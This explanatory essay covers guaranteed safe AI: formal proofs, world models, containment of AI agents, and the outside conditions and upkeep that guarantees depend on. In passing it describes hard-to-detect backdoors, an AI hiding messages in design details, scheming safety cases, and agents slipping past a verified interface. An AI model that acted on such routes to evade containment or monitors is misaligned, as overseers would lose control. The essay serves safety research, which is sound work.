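# Guaranteed safe AI and the "safety bubble": what formal guarantees assume, what they cost outsiders, and what keeps them valid

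## What a guaranteed safe AI system is

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is an AI safety research programme that aims to give AI-controlled systems a mathematical guarantee that they will not cause specified harms, or will cause them only with a probability below a stated limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the programme and grouped under it several existing research agendas that shared the same outline. David Dalrymple, the first author, was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme of this kind. The "safety bubble" is a metaphor for the boundary that such a guarantee puts around a system. Critics object that a bubble shifts burdens onto the people outside it and lasts only while other people maintain it.

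The case for the programme starts with a comparison to older industries. Regulators hold aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to strict standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of comparably dangerous AI should likewise have to show that it is safe. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders achieved this without formal proofs, so the example supports modelling a system more than proving things about it.

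### Formal proof about a machine

People usually check whether a machine is safe by running it in a selection of situations and looking for failures. Any failure they find is real, but finding none doesn't show that the machine is safe in situations they didn't try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. Sabotage is even harder to catch, because a saboteur can give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

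Formal verification is a branch of computer science that verifies a machine by proof rather than by testing it on a sample of cases. It needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what must hold, and a *model*, a mathematical description of the machine and of whatever in its surroundings matters to the specification. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps from the model to the specification. A *checker* is a program that accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

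A program can check a proof mechanically, even though finding one takes scarce expertise. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. People therefore don't have to trust, or even understand, whoever found the proof, so an AI system can supply it. They still have to trust the checker and satisfy themselves that the model and the specification are right. The components that a proof assumes to be correct make up its *trusted base*.

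### A water tank from start to finish

Take a tank that is 100 cm deep. Water enters through a valve and leaves through a drain. Once a minute, a controller reads a level sensor and opens or shuts the valve for the next minute.

The specification is that the level stays below 100 cm at all times. The model describes how the level changes over a minute:

level at the end = level at the start + inflow − outflow

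The engineer does not know the inflow and outflow exactly, so she writes down limits. The inflow is between 0 and 4 cm a minute with the valve open, and zero with it shut. The outflow can be zero or more, which allows for a blocked drain. The sensor is accurate to within 1 cm. She then gives the controller one rule: open the valve only if the reading is 94 cm or less.

The proof shows that the level never passes 99 cm, which is slightly stronger than the specification. Suppose a minute begins with the level at 99 cm or below. If the reading is above 94 cm, the valve is shut, so no water enters and the level cannot rise. If the reading is 94 cm or less, the true level is at most 95 cm, and one minute of inflow adds at most 4 cm, so the level reaches at most 99 cm. In both cases the minute ends at 99 cm or below, so the same argument applies to the next minute. A tank that starts at or below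 99 cm therefore stays there for as long as it runs.

These few lines cover all of the infinitely many histories of inflow and outflow within the limits, whereas a tester who watched the tank for a year would see only one.

The proof also assumes that the inflow is at most 4 cm a minute. If the water company raises the pressure and the inflow reaches 7 cm a minute, the valve can open when the water is at 95 cm, and the tank will overflow within a minute. Heavy rain could also make an open tank overflow with the valve shut. In both cases the proof is still valid, but its model no longer describes the tank. The limit on inflow is an *outside condition*, a fact about the world beyond the tank that the guarantee assumes and that somebody else has to keep true.

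### Over-approximation

The engineer's model includes some behaviour that will never occur, such as a drain that stays blocked for a century. A model that contains every possible behaviour and some impossible ones is called an *over-approximation*. If the tank is safe in all these behaviours, it is safe in the real ones, so the proof is sound. However, the rule may be stricter than the real tank requires.

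Much of the programme's answer to sceptics depends on this idea. Sceptics usually object that no model matches the world. A co-author of the paper replied in a forum post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without specifying the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people in the same way, by listing a set of things a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would have to establish safety for each.

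People disagree about how far this extends. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations of this kind are feasible. In the co-author's own example, engineers at Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody had proved a limit on the error of those springs, so the example supports the claim that simple models are useful but leaves open whether anyone can build sound ones.

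Monitoring a system after release can be useful even if its guarantee is real, though the same commenter thought it would then be pointless. In the tank example, a flow meter on the inlet would check the 4 cm assumption, which the proof uses but cannot establish. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors for this purpose, along with a trustworthy backup system that takes over when observations depart from the model.

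### Certain, bounded and asymptotic guarantees

Guarantees come in several strengths. The tank proof is of the plain yes-or-no kind: within the model, overflow is impossible.

A weaker guarantee puts a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a regulator on the inlet keeps the inflow to 4 cm and has at most a probability ε of failing in each minute. The tank then stays below its rim for n minutes with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues give this formula for any world model that may be wrong at each step. Even small risks add up quickly over many steps. A year has 525,600 minutes, so with ε at one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 59% chance of a year without overflow. With ε at one in a billion, the upper limit on the year's risk falls to about 1 in 1,900.

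An asymptotic guarantee is weaker still. An engineer might simulate random inflow histories to estimate how often the tank overflows, using a method that provably approaches the right answer as computing time grows. At any point, the simulation may still have missed a rare surge. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at a given moment, though it becomes more trustworthy with more computation.

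### The definition and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues define a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces or checks the evidence that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

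They add that the specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification, over-approximating them where feasible.

An appendix gives the formal definition. A policy π maps everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. Returning a set lets the modeller express Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. A GS AI system is a combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ in which the verifier's result lies within a permissible range. For the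 tank, π is the valve rule and m is the equation with its limits. One can set ψ to 1 if the level stays below the rim in every modelled history and 0 otherwise, and the proof shows that it is 1.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and the paper grades all three.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
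| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, open to tests against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties | Random tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
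| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, each with a human audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what is still uncovered after a finite time |
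| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The numbers rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it were made to work, not by how likely it is to succeed. A 5 in one column does not correspond to a 5 in another. One system can also mix levels, such as by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

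Two of the gradings look generous. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, but an engineer's equation for a tank, even a carefully audited one, is not proved from the laws of physics. They also say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition allows asymptotic guarantees, which are at levels 6 and 7. Some systems could therefore qualify as guaranteed safe without a firm limit on harm at any particular moment.

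### Proofs about the AI, its output and its enclosure

Suppose now that a neural network takes over the valve. An engineer who wants a proof has to decide what the proof is about.

She could try to prove that the network itself is safe, meaning that it keeps the valve shut above 94 cm whatever sequence of readings it receives. This is the hardest option, because the network contains no readable rule and she would have to reason about its learned weights. Algorithms for this exist, but some work only on restricted classes of network.

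She could leave the network alone and prove that its output is safe. The network proposes a valve schedule for the next hour, the verifier checks that schedule against the model, and a *gatekeeper* lets it through only if it passes. This works even if the network is badly trained or hostile, because each schedule needs its own proof. Dalrymple and colleagues mean this arrangement when they write that the verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world.

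A gatekeeper needs a fallback for when nothing passes its check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler, more conservative one. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety from there. If not, the simple controller takes over. For the tank, the simple controller would just shut the valve.

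A capable AI might also hide a message in irrelevant details of an engineering design, even if the design is proven to meet every safety requirement. The co-author proposes requiring a second proof, that the design is the only correct solution. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few design problems have a unique solution as they stand, so people would have to specify them much more tightly. The co-author allows for a looser version that limits how much information the choice of solution can carry.

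The remaining option is to prove that the enclosure holds. The engineer fits an interlock that shuts the valve above 94 cm regardless of the network's output. The original proof then applies unchanged, and she needs to do it only once.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, carried out such a proof for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Agents usually run inside a framework, ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as writing a file or sending data. They verified a small framework, PocketFlow, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. They represented the AI as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action. This is the most extreme form of over-approximation, since it assumes nothing about the AI's goals or intelligence. Dafny then had to confirm that the framework emits only permitted effects,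 whatever action the AI returns.

They first proved the policy safe on an abstract version of the framework. They then proved that each step of a detailed version matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding effect, so the policy is also safe on the detailed version. Both proofs are machine-checked.

Moon and Varshney call the result universal, in contrast to empirical guarantees, which come from attacking a model in tests, and distributional ones, which hold only for an assumed range of inputs. The proof is universal only over the AI's possible actions. It assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, a condition they name *effect exclusivity*. It doesn't cover bugs in the operating system, the Python runtime or the hardware. They mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and they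 recommend keeping a conventional sandbox underneath. Their trusted base excludes the AI but includes the policy itself, the definitions that link the abstract version to the detailed one, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions in.

A proof of one of these claims does little to establish the others. An agent inside a verified framework can still lie to its user, and Moon and Varshney place truthfulness outside their scope. Their theorem also doesn't establish whether a permitted action is harmful, because that depends on what the action does in the world, and their model stops at the boundary. The GS AI definition requires a world model that continues past it. The co-author states in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the programme aims for high-security containment that still lets people get useful results out of a powerful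 system, and that it does not address the AI's intentions.

### Its place among safety approaches

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It lists "guaranteed safety by design" under developing trustworthy systems, alongside work on training data, robustness and honesty. That topic covers translating learned algorithms into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling large systems from small verified parts.

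The participants accepted that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, and hoped that quantitative methods could one day make AI as well assured as jet engines and nuclear reactors. But they also stated that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. This admission carries some weight because Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-wrote the GS AI paper, sat on the planning committee, and Dalrymple was a contributor.

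The document also separates verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification was what people needed. Formal proof helps only with verification. If the tank's owner wanted a dry cellar, a proof about the rim would not rule out a leaking pipe.

Work from 2026 has taken two directions. Moon and Varshney narrowed the target to software that people can already verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) addresses the harder component. It proposes agents that learn a world model while building a simplified, symbolic version for a verifier to work on, with a measurable error between the two, which the table-tennis springs lacked. The paper sets out a research direction and draws on partial results. Dalrymple and colleagues present the programme as something to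 combine with testing and other layers of defence.

### Strict enough to be safe, loose enough to be useful

A more cautious model makes the system less useful. For the tank, the proof works for any valve threshold up to 98 − Q, where Q is the largest inflow per minute that the model allows. With Q at 4, the threshold can be as high as 94. An engineer who worried about a burst main might set Q at 40, and the valve would then have to shut at a reading of 58. With the usual inflow, the water would never rise past 63 cm, leaving more than a third of the tank empty. With Q above 99, the guarantee still holds, but the valve never opens and nobody can use the tank.

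A commenter raised the same problem for AI under the announcement of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The commenter expected that a system required to act conservatively under a whole range of safety specifications would end up paralyzed. It would either do nothing or keep the world locked into whichever path counted as least harmful, even if that path was not a good one. The commenter also doubted that a system could help in ways its makers had not considered and still be incapable of producing harmful output, since the same freedom would allow harm they had not considered.

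The reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the approach would most likely fail by producing a system that does nothing, but said that some valuable tasks should avoid this problem. Its example was robots that install solar panels without injuring animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that speak to people only from a highly structured script. To prevent lock-in, the reply proposed penalising a system for fixing more facts about the future than an agreed risk threshold requires, and limiting the system's goals to a set period. The commenter responded that the penalty would also discourage the system from making likely the many things that people want but no specification mentions, and that a time limit seems to discard any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

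The two sides disagreed less about general-purpose chatbots than their tone suggests. The reply held that a chatbot at or above human level could not be safe until researchers had solved the much larger problem of aligning AI with human values. The later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, also excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. This leaves guaranteed safe AI as a method for tasks whose acceptable results people can describe in advance, in fields with solid science behind them. The post's examples are electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes.

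The dispute is then about how much useful work fits that description. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work does, and how anyone would over-approximate human psychology for a system clever enough to exploit people. The post argues that many narrow applications could together have a wide reach. This is plausible for infrastructure but has little bearing on tasks that consist of persuading, advising or teaching people.

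## The safety bubble: its assumptions and the objections about outside costs and upkeep

Suppose engineers obtain a guarantee for an AI whose task suits the method, such as balancing an electrical grid. The guarantee holds at a *verified boundary*, the line around a system where engineers enforce the property they have proved. The safety bubble is that line pictured as a closed surface. Usually the danger is inside and the public is outside, but a hospital could also put a bubble around its records to keep attackers out.

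The safety bubble resembles Dalrymple's image of a "containment vessel" for AI and engineers' idea of a *safety envelope*, the set of situations in which they know a system to be safe. *Safe AI* (2022) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, where the car has to keep a minimum distance from the objects around it.

A closed surface looks self-sufficient, and in this respect the picture misleads. Every guarantee depends on people, equipment and institutions beyond the boundary.

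### What has to be true for a bubble to hold

People have to be able to tell the inside of the bubble from the outside, which is easy for a tank but often hard for an AI system. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This one argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) that they could not tell whether the case covered only the trained model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs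 Android, Chrome and Gmail. Deployment across all of Google would give the model many more ways to do harm.

Every harmful path also has to cross the line and be included in the model, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Their theorem does not cover paths such as direct calls to Python, network or file access that the agent has by default, and signals that leak through timing. An engineer has to close these by other means. If an agent finds one open, the theorem is still true but does not apply to what the agent does next.

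The specification has to capture the harm. A check at the boundary can inspect the type of an action and its details, such as the address on an email, but not what the email means. A rule that allows email to customers will therefore allow a fraudulent invoice as well as a delivery date. The DeepMind case did not even define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

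The enforcement has to stay as it was when the engineer did the proof. If a plumber later fits the tank with a wider valve, the proof no longer applies.

The outside conditions also have to hold. For the tank, the water company must keep the inflow at or below 4 cm a minute. The DeepMind case relied on a much vaguer condition, that ordinary workplace oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers found two counterexamples, in which one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone being stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

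Finally, enough other systems have to be enclosed too, because a proof about one system gives little protection against the others. This matters most for the most ambitious versions of the idea. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, wants the laws of physics to make it impossible for an adversary with a superintelligent AI to launch a nuclear war or create a pandemic. A proof about one company's AI cannot achieve that, because the adversary could use another company's. The protection would have to surround nearly everything an attacker needs.

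### From a proof to a risk figure

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a standard way in computer science to state what a proof depends on. The proof shows that if conditions A hold, property G holds. For the tank, A includes the limits on the inflow and the sensor error, and G is that the water stays below the rim.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, apply this to cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee G, which is about the real system in its real surroundings. In simplified form, their rule is:

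(the model satisfies Ĝ) and (the assumptions A hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies G)

A proof establishes only the first part. The second is a factual question that somebody has to check. One of their examples is the assumption that the data a system receives in use follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. If that stops being true, a safety figure based on the old data is no longer reliable.

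The same logic gives a limit on risk. Let *e* be an upper limit on the probability of harm in a year in which every condition holds. Harm can happen in two ways: with all the conditions intact, or with at least one of them broken. The probability of the first is at most *e*. The probability of the second cannot exceed the probability that some condition fails. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ e + P(some condition fails)

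In an invented example, *e* is one in a million and the guarantee depends on twenty independent outside conditions, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 1.98%, which is nearly 20,000 times *e*. Over ten years, the limit rises to about 18%. The table shows how various changes affect the yearly limit.

| Change to the example | Upper limit on yearly risk |
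|---|---|
| None | 1.981% |
| A perfect proof, with e = 0 | 1.981% |
| One condition fewer | 1.883% |
| Each condition fails half as often | 0.995% |
| A monitor catches nine in ten failures in time to prevent harm | 0.200% |
| Each condition fails three times as often | 5.832% |

Improving the proof, even enough to reduce *e* to zero, would barely lower the limit. Removing a single outside condition would lower it almost a thousand times as much, so an engineer with money to spend on this system should spend it on the conditions outside the proof.

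The monitor has the largest effect, if it works and the system has a safe state to fall back on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls safety claims that include such a monitor "envelope-constrained". These claims hold only within validated limits, and the system must halt, reduce its functions or hand over to a person when it detects that it has left them. A plain constrained claim has no such fallback. One example is the claim that a system is safe when it takes only text input from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. If somebody connects that system to the internet, the claim no longer holds, but nothing requires the system to respond.

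The 2% figure is an upper limit, since a failed condition doesn't always lead to harm. For example, a brief surge in the inflow does no harm if the tank is half empty. Even if the conditions depend on each other, the chance that at least one of the twenty fails can't exceed 20 × 0.1%, or 2%. The main danger is a common cause that makes every condition less reliable at once, as in the last row of the table. The formula also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

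In practice, the lists of assumptions are poor. Li and colleagues extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and the monitoring of systems in use. They report that most assumptions about such systems are informal, scattered and rarely stated in a form that anyone could test. Papers often underspecify what they assume about sensors and perception, and rarely state what they assume about neural networks. Without a testable statement, nobody can estimate how often a condition fails, so nobody can estimate the second term. The survey also left out research on security and human-machine interaction, where many of the outside conditions for an AI system would lie.

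Some people who take the dangers of AI very seriously reject the search for proofs on similar grounds. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No", because people may be wrong about how the world works, and a proof about an AI may then not hold for how it behaves. In the formula, being wrong about the world is another way for a condition to fail, and probably the hardest to quantify. This is a good reason not to quote *e* alone as the risk, but a weaker reason to give up on proof, because the objection applies to any other argument for safety too.

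### Costs for people outside

Suppose a stream feeds the tank. Each time the controller shuts the valve to keep the water below the rim, the stream runs into a neighbour's field instead. The proof still holds, because the specification covers only the rim. Economists call the flooding of the field an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who neither run the system nor agreed to it. The engineer could add the field to her model and require that it stay dry too, but there may be no valve rule that meets both requirements.

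An outside condition can also require someone else to act. The 4 cm condition costs the tank's owner nothing if the water company already limits its pressure, but if the company has to install a regulator, it pays for equipment that the owner's guarantee depends on.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through an AI example of this, using an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers asked whether RobotCorp could reuse DeepMind's safety case, as a manufacturer might reuse the safety documents for a bought-in part, and concluded that it could do so only to a very limited extent. DeepMind's argument relied on its own internal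 oversight, which customers don't get when they acquire the AI. The harm threshold was also wrong for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, while the reviewers had taken DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion.

RobotCorp would therefore have to design and justify its own controls. Barrett and colleagues call this "a major structural problem" for a technology with millions of downstream users. They recommend that AI developers supply safety documents for the model as a component, stating the conditions of use and what the customer must do to meet them. Standards for cars, railways and industrial electronics already provide for such documents. Customers would then know before buying what controls they need, though they would still have to provide them. RobotCorp is fictional, so the exercise cannot show how large this burden is, but DeepMind's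 reliance on its own oversight is part of a real safety case.

People outside may also bear more risk because safety work makes it easier to release AI systems. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, since its effect depends on who receives it and how they use it. For example, an AI that reliably obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building an unsafe AI. He added that whenever researchers get better at making AI do what people want, companies almost immediately use the improvement to ship products and build internal tools faster. Critch wanted researchers to continue their work but form a *social model*, an explicit account of how individuals, businesses and governments will use their results.

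His argument is about technical safety work in general, but it also applies to a safety bubble. A company that can prove its agent stays within bounds has a reason to give the agent more access and sell it to more people.

One reader objected that Critch was working out the consequences of particular beliefs about AI rather than finding a logical error in other people's thinking. If the main danger is an AI that nobody can steer, then better steering helps on balance, even if it also brings powerful AI sooner. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks safety work is generally harmful, but it doesn't refute Critch's narrower claim, because the reader also has to predict how people will use the result.

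Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" problem, in which a real improvement in safety can leave the public worse off. Extra safety work can make a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. They wrote about alignment, meaning how far an AI acts as its developer intended, but the incentives are the same for a formal guarantee.

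Invented numbers can illustrate how the valley arises. A system would earn its developer $10 million a year. An accident would cost $1 billion, of which the developer would pay a tenth and other people the rest. Release is worthwhile for the developer if the yearly chance of an accident is below 10%, but for society as a whole only if it is below 1%, counting the developer's earnings as the only benefit. At a risk of 15%, the developer keeps the system off the market, so it hurts nobody. Safety work then cuts the risk to 5%, and the developer releases the system. The expected loss is now $50 million a year, of which $45 million falls on other people, in return for $10 million in earnings. Further safety work that cut the risk below 1% would make release worthwhile for society as a whole.

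If a guarantee of one in a million depends on the twenty conditions in the earlier example, and each failure leads to an accident, the risk is about 2% and the system is still in the valley. People who look only at *e* will not notice, because at a risk of one in a million the expected loss is only $1,000 a year, which would put the system far beyond the valley. Guest and colleagues call this kind of mistake the "false sense of security" problem, in which people believe the risk is low and don't take precautions they would otherwise have taken.

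They also think these problems are manageable, and they support more alignment work. For the dangerous valley, they suggest licensing, so that a regulator can block releases that pose more risk than society will accept, and strong security, so that reckless groups cannot steal a model and release it. To limit the damage from false confidence, they recommend outside audits and the ability to withdraw a system if serious problems appear. Most of this work falls to regulators and other institutions outside the bubble.

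A bubble can also benefit outsiders. Securing the software that runs a power grid helps everyone connected to the grid, including people who paid nothing towards the proof. Whether a particular bubble helps or harms outsiders depends partly on what would have happened without it.

### Keeping the guarantee valid

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues that people must actively maintain safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she describes it as a control problem for an entire organisation, including both its people and its machines. Even if a system is designed safely, people have to watch for anomalies and near misses after its release, find out what caused them, and change the system in response. Without this work, complex systems tend to drift towards higher risk.

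Drift often has mundane causes. A machine-learning researcher who recommended Leveson's book to an advocate of provable safety said the biggest threats are often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover. Suppose a technician checks the tank's flow meter every month. The tank has never overflowed, so the owner cuts the check to once a year to save money. Nothing happens for a long time, which seems to confirm that the monthly checks were unnecessary. If the owner cuts every check this way, all the outside conditions become less reliable together, and the risk can triple without any change to the proof.

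According to *Safe AI*, people still know little about how to construct safety envelopes systematically. Even when nobody neglects an existing envelope, people have to keep adapting it, because the system's behaviour, the places where it is used and the risk that society accepts all change.

Safety cases for AI show what this means in practice. In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, operators keep using and updating the safety case for as long as the system runs. The reviewers of the DeepMind case think AI needs the same practice, which they call operational continuity. At a minimum, they want a safety case to define:

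- the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider release;
- how staff collect information from daily use, including near misses, and feed it back into the assessment of risk;
- the limits beyond which the case no longer applies, in terms of model version, setting and level of capability.

DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but the reviewers found that the case did not tie this limit to anything measurable. They warn that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a way to keep it valid.

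The developer's own work can speed up that decline. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and the *situational awareness*, or knowledge of its own circumstances, that it would need to scheme. A model is also a better product if it understands its situation, plans creatively and can tell what people are thinking, so the developer was trying to add many of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on. The reviewers recommend that such a case state in advance what behaviour would invalidate it.

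The review is limited evidence about DeepMind because the team had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed a real release decision or was only research. The team praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. The case rested on tests of the model rather than formal proof, but a proof about a particular model version would also lapse at the next update, so it would need the same triggers and limits.

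Barrett and colleagues tried to meet these requirements in the RobotCorp exercise. Their boundary included the Gemini 2.5 model as RobotCorp had configured it, its permissions, the controls that monitor its code, the updates that help the robots withstand bad code, and monitoring of the company's other computer systems. They also listed what the case relies on but does not assure, including the original model as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the person who makes the final decision. The claim lasts three months. If RobotCorp switches to a new model version, the agent loses its right to add code until the company revalidates it.

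The team first tried to justify general use of the model and found no sound case for it. They then limited the use to product development and widened the boundary to include how RobotCorp develops software, how it learns from mistakes, and the surroundings of its robots. They also scaled back the decision from releasing the agent to investing in more controls and evidence. With a wider boundary, the company itself checks some conditions that would otherwise fall outside, but it also has more to maintain. The team did not compare the cost of this with the savings from the coding agent, so the exercise doesn't show whether RobotCorp should want the agent.

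They also warn about the opposite move, in which a case appears consistent only because its authors have drawn the boundary too narrowly. Several doubts about their own case remained open. For example, the agent might act faster than its overseers can respond, or four safeguards that the case treats as sufficient together might fail for the same reason. Long use of the agent might also change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The team thought that no further evidence or better argument could settle this last doubt, and that only continued observation would reveal such changes.

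### The defence

Nora Ammann, the co-author who answered the programme's critics in 2025, accepts that guarantees depend on assumptions. Her reply was aimed mainly at critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubt how much of the world anyone can model or prove things about, but it also applies to the objections about costs and upkeep. She argues that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. For example, a company that tests its model and releases it assumes that users will behave like the testers and that its monitoring works. Unlike that company, a GS AI project has to write its assumptions down, so other people can inspect, dispute and revise them.

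This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone. The formula for risk also applies to a tested system, but with a less certain *e* and a second term that nobody has itemised. But a formal method doesn't automatically make assumptions explicit. Many of the papers with formal guarantees that Li and colleagues surveyed left important assumptions vague. An audit is possible only if the developer publishes the full list of assumptions in a form that outsiders can test.

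Ammann also repeats the programme's comparison of AI with aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which shows that societies can enforce strict safety standards for decades. The comparison also supports Leveson's view, because these industries combine sound designs with inspections, incident reports and continuing maintenance. As the reviewers of the DeepMind case note, these industries never rely on product tests alone, but also require evidence about the organisation behind the product. Aviation is therefore a precedent for a guarantee maintained with a permanent staff and budget.

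In the programme's one proposal that deals directly with upkeep, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a developer could release an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. Neglect would then interrupt the service instead of letting the system become unsafe unnoticed. A shorter period makes each proof easier but requires more frequent checks. A missed deadline would harm the people who depend on the service, and that harm could be serious for a power grid.

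Proofs also offer outsiders a benefit that testing has trouble matching. Ammann points out that rival companies or governments could check a proof without trusting one another. For example, a laboratory might prove that it had trained a model with no more than an agreed amount of computing power. It could do this without disclosing its secrets by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

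The researcher who recommended Leveson's book also suggested changing the name to "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The advocate he was addressing, who had written about self-driving cars, liked the idea and retitled his article. Measuring progress this way fits the arithmetic, since the outside conditions account for almost all of the risk in the example. But it doesn't cover the externality objection, because an engineer can shrink the assumptions about a tank to almost nothing and still flood the field next door.

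### Four questions for any guarantee

The defence and the objections partly concern different things, so a verdict on bubbles in general would not be very informative. A particular guarantee is easier to judge, with four questions:

1. What does the proof establish? The answer should name the property, the boundary where it holds and the period it covers. "The water stays below the rim" is an answer, and "the tank is safe" is not.
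2. What does it assume? A useful list includes the trusted base and the outside conditions, with an estimate of how often each one fails and a way to notice when it does.
3. Who outside pays, and who gains? This includes people who have to change their behaviour to make an assumption true. The comparison should be with what would have happened without the guarantee, which may mean a less safe system or no system at all.
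4. Who maintains it? Somebody needs the money, the authority and a continuing reason to do the work. It also matters whether the system stops or carries on as before when they no longer do it.

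## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what was proved and what the proof costs to keep

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code behaves as its specification requires. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute with government funding, and the University of New South Wales finished the original proof in 2009. Engineers have extended and repaired it ever since, so there are about seventeen years of evidence on what this verified boundary costs to keep.

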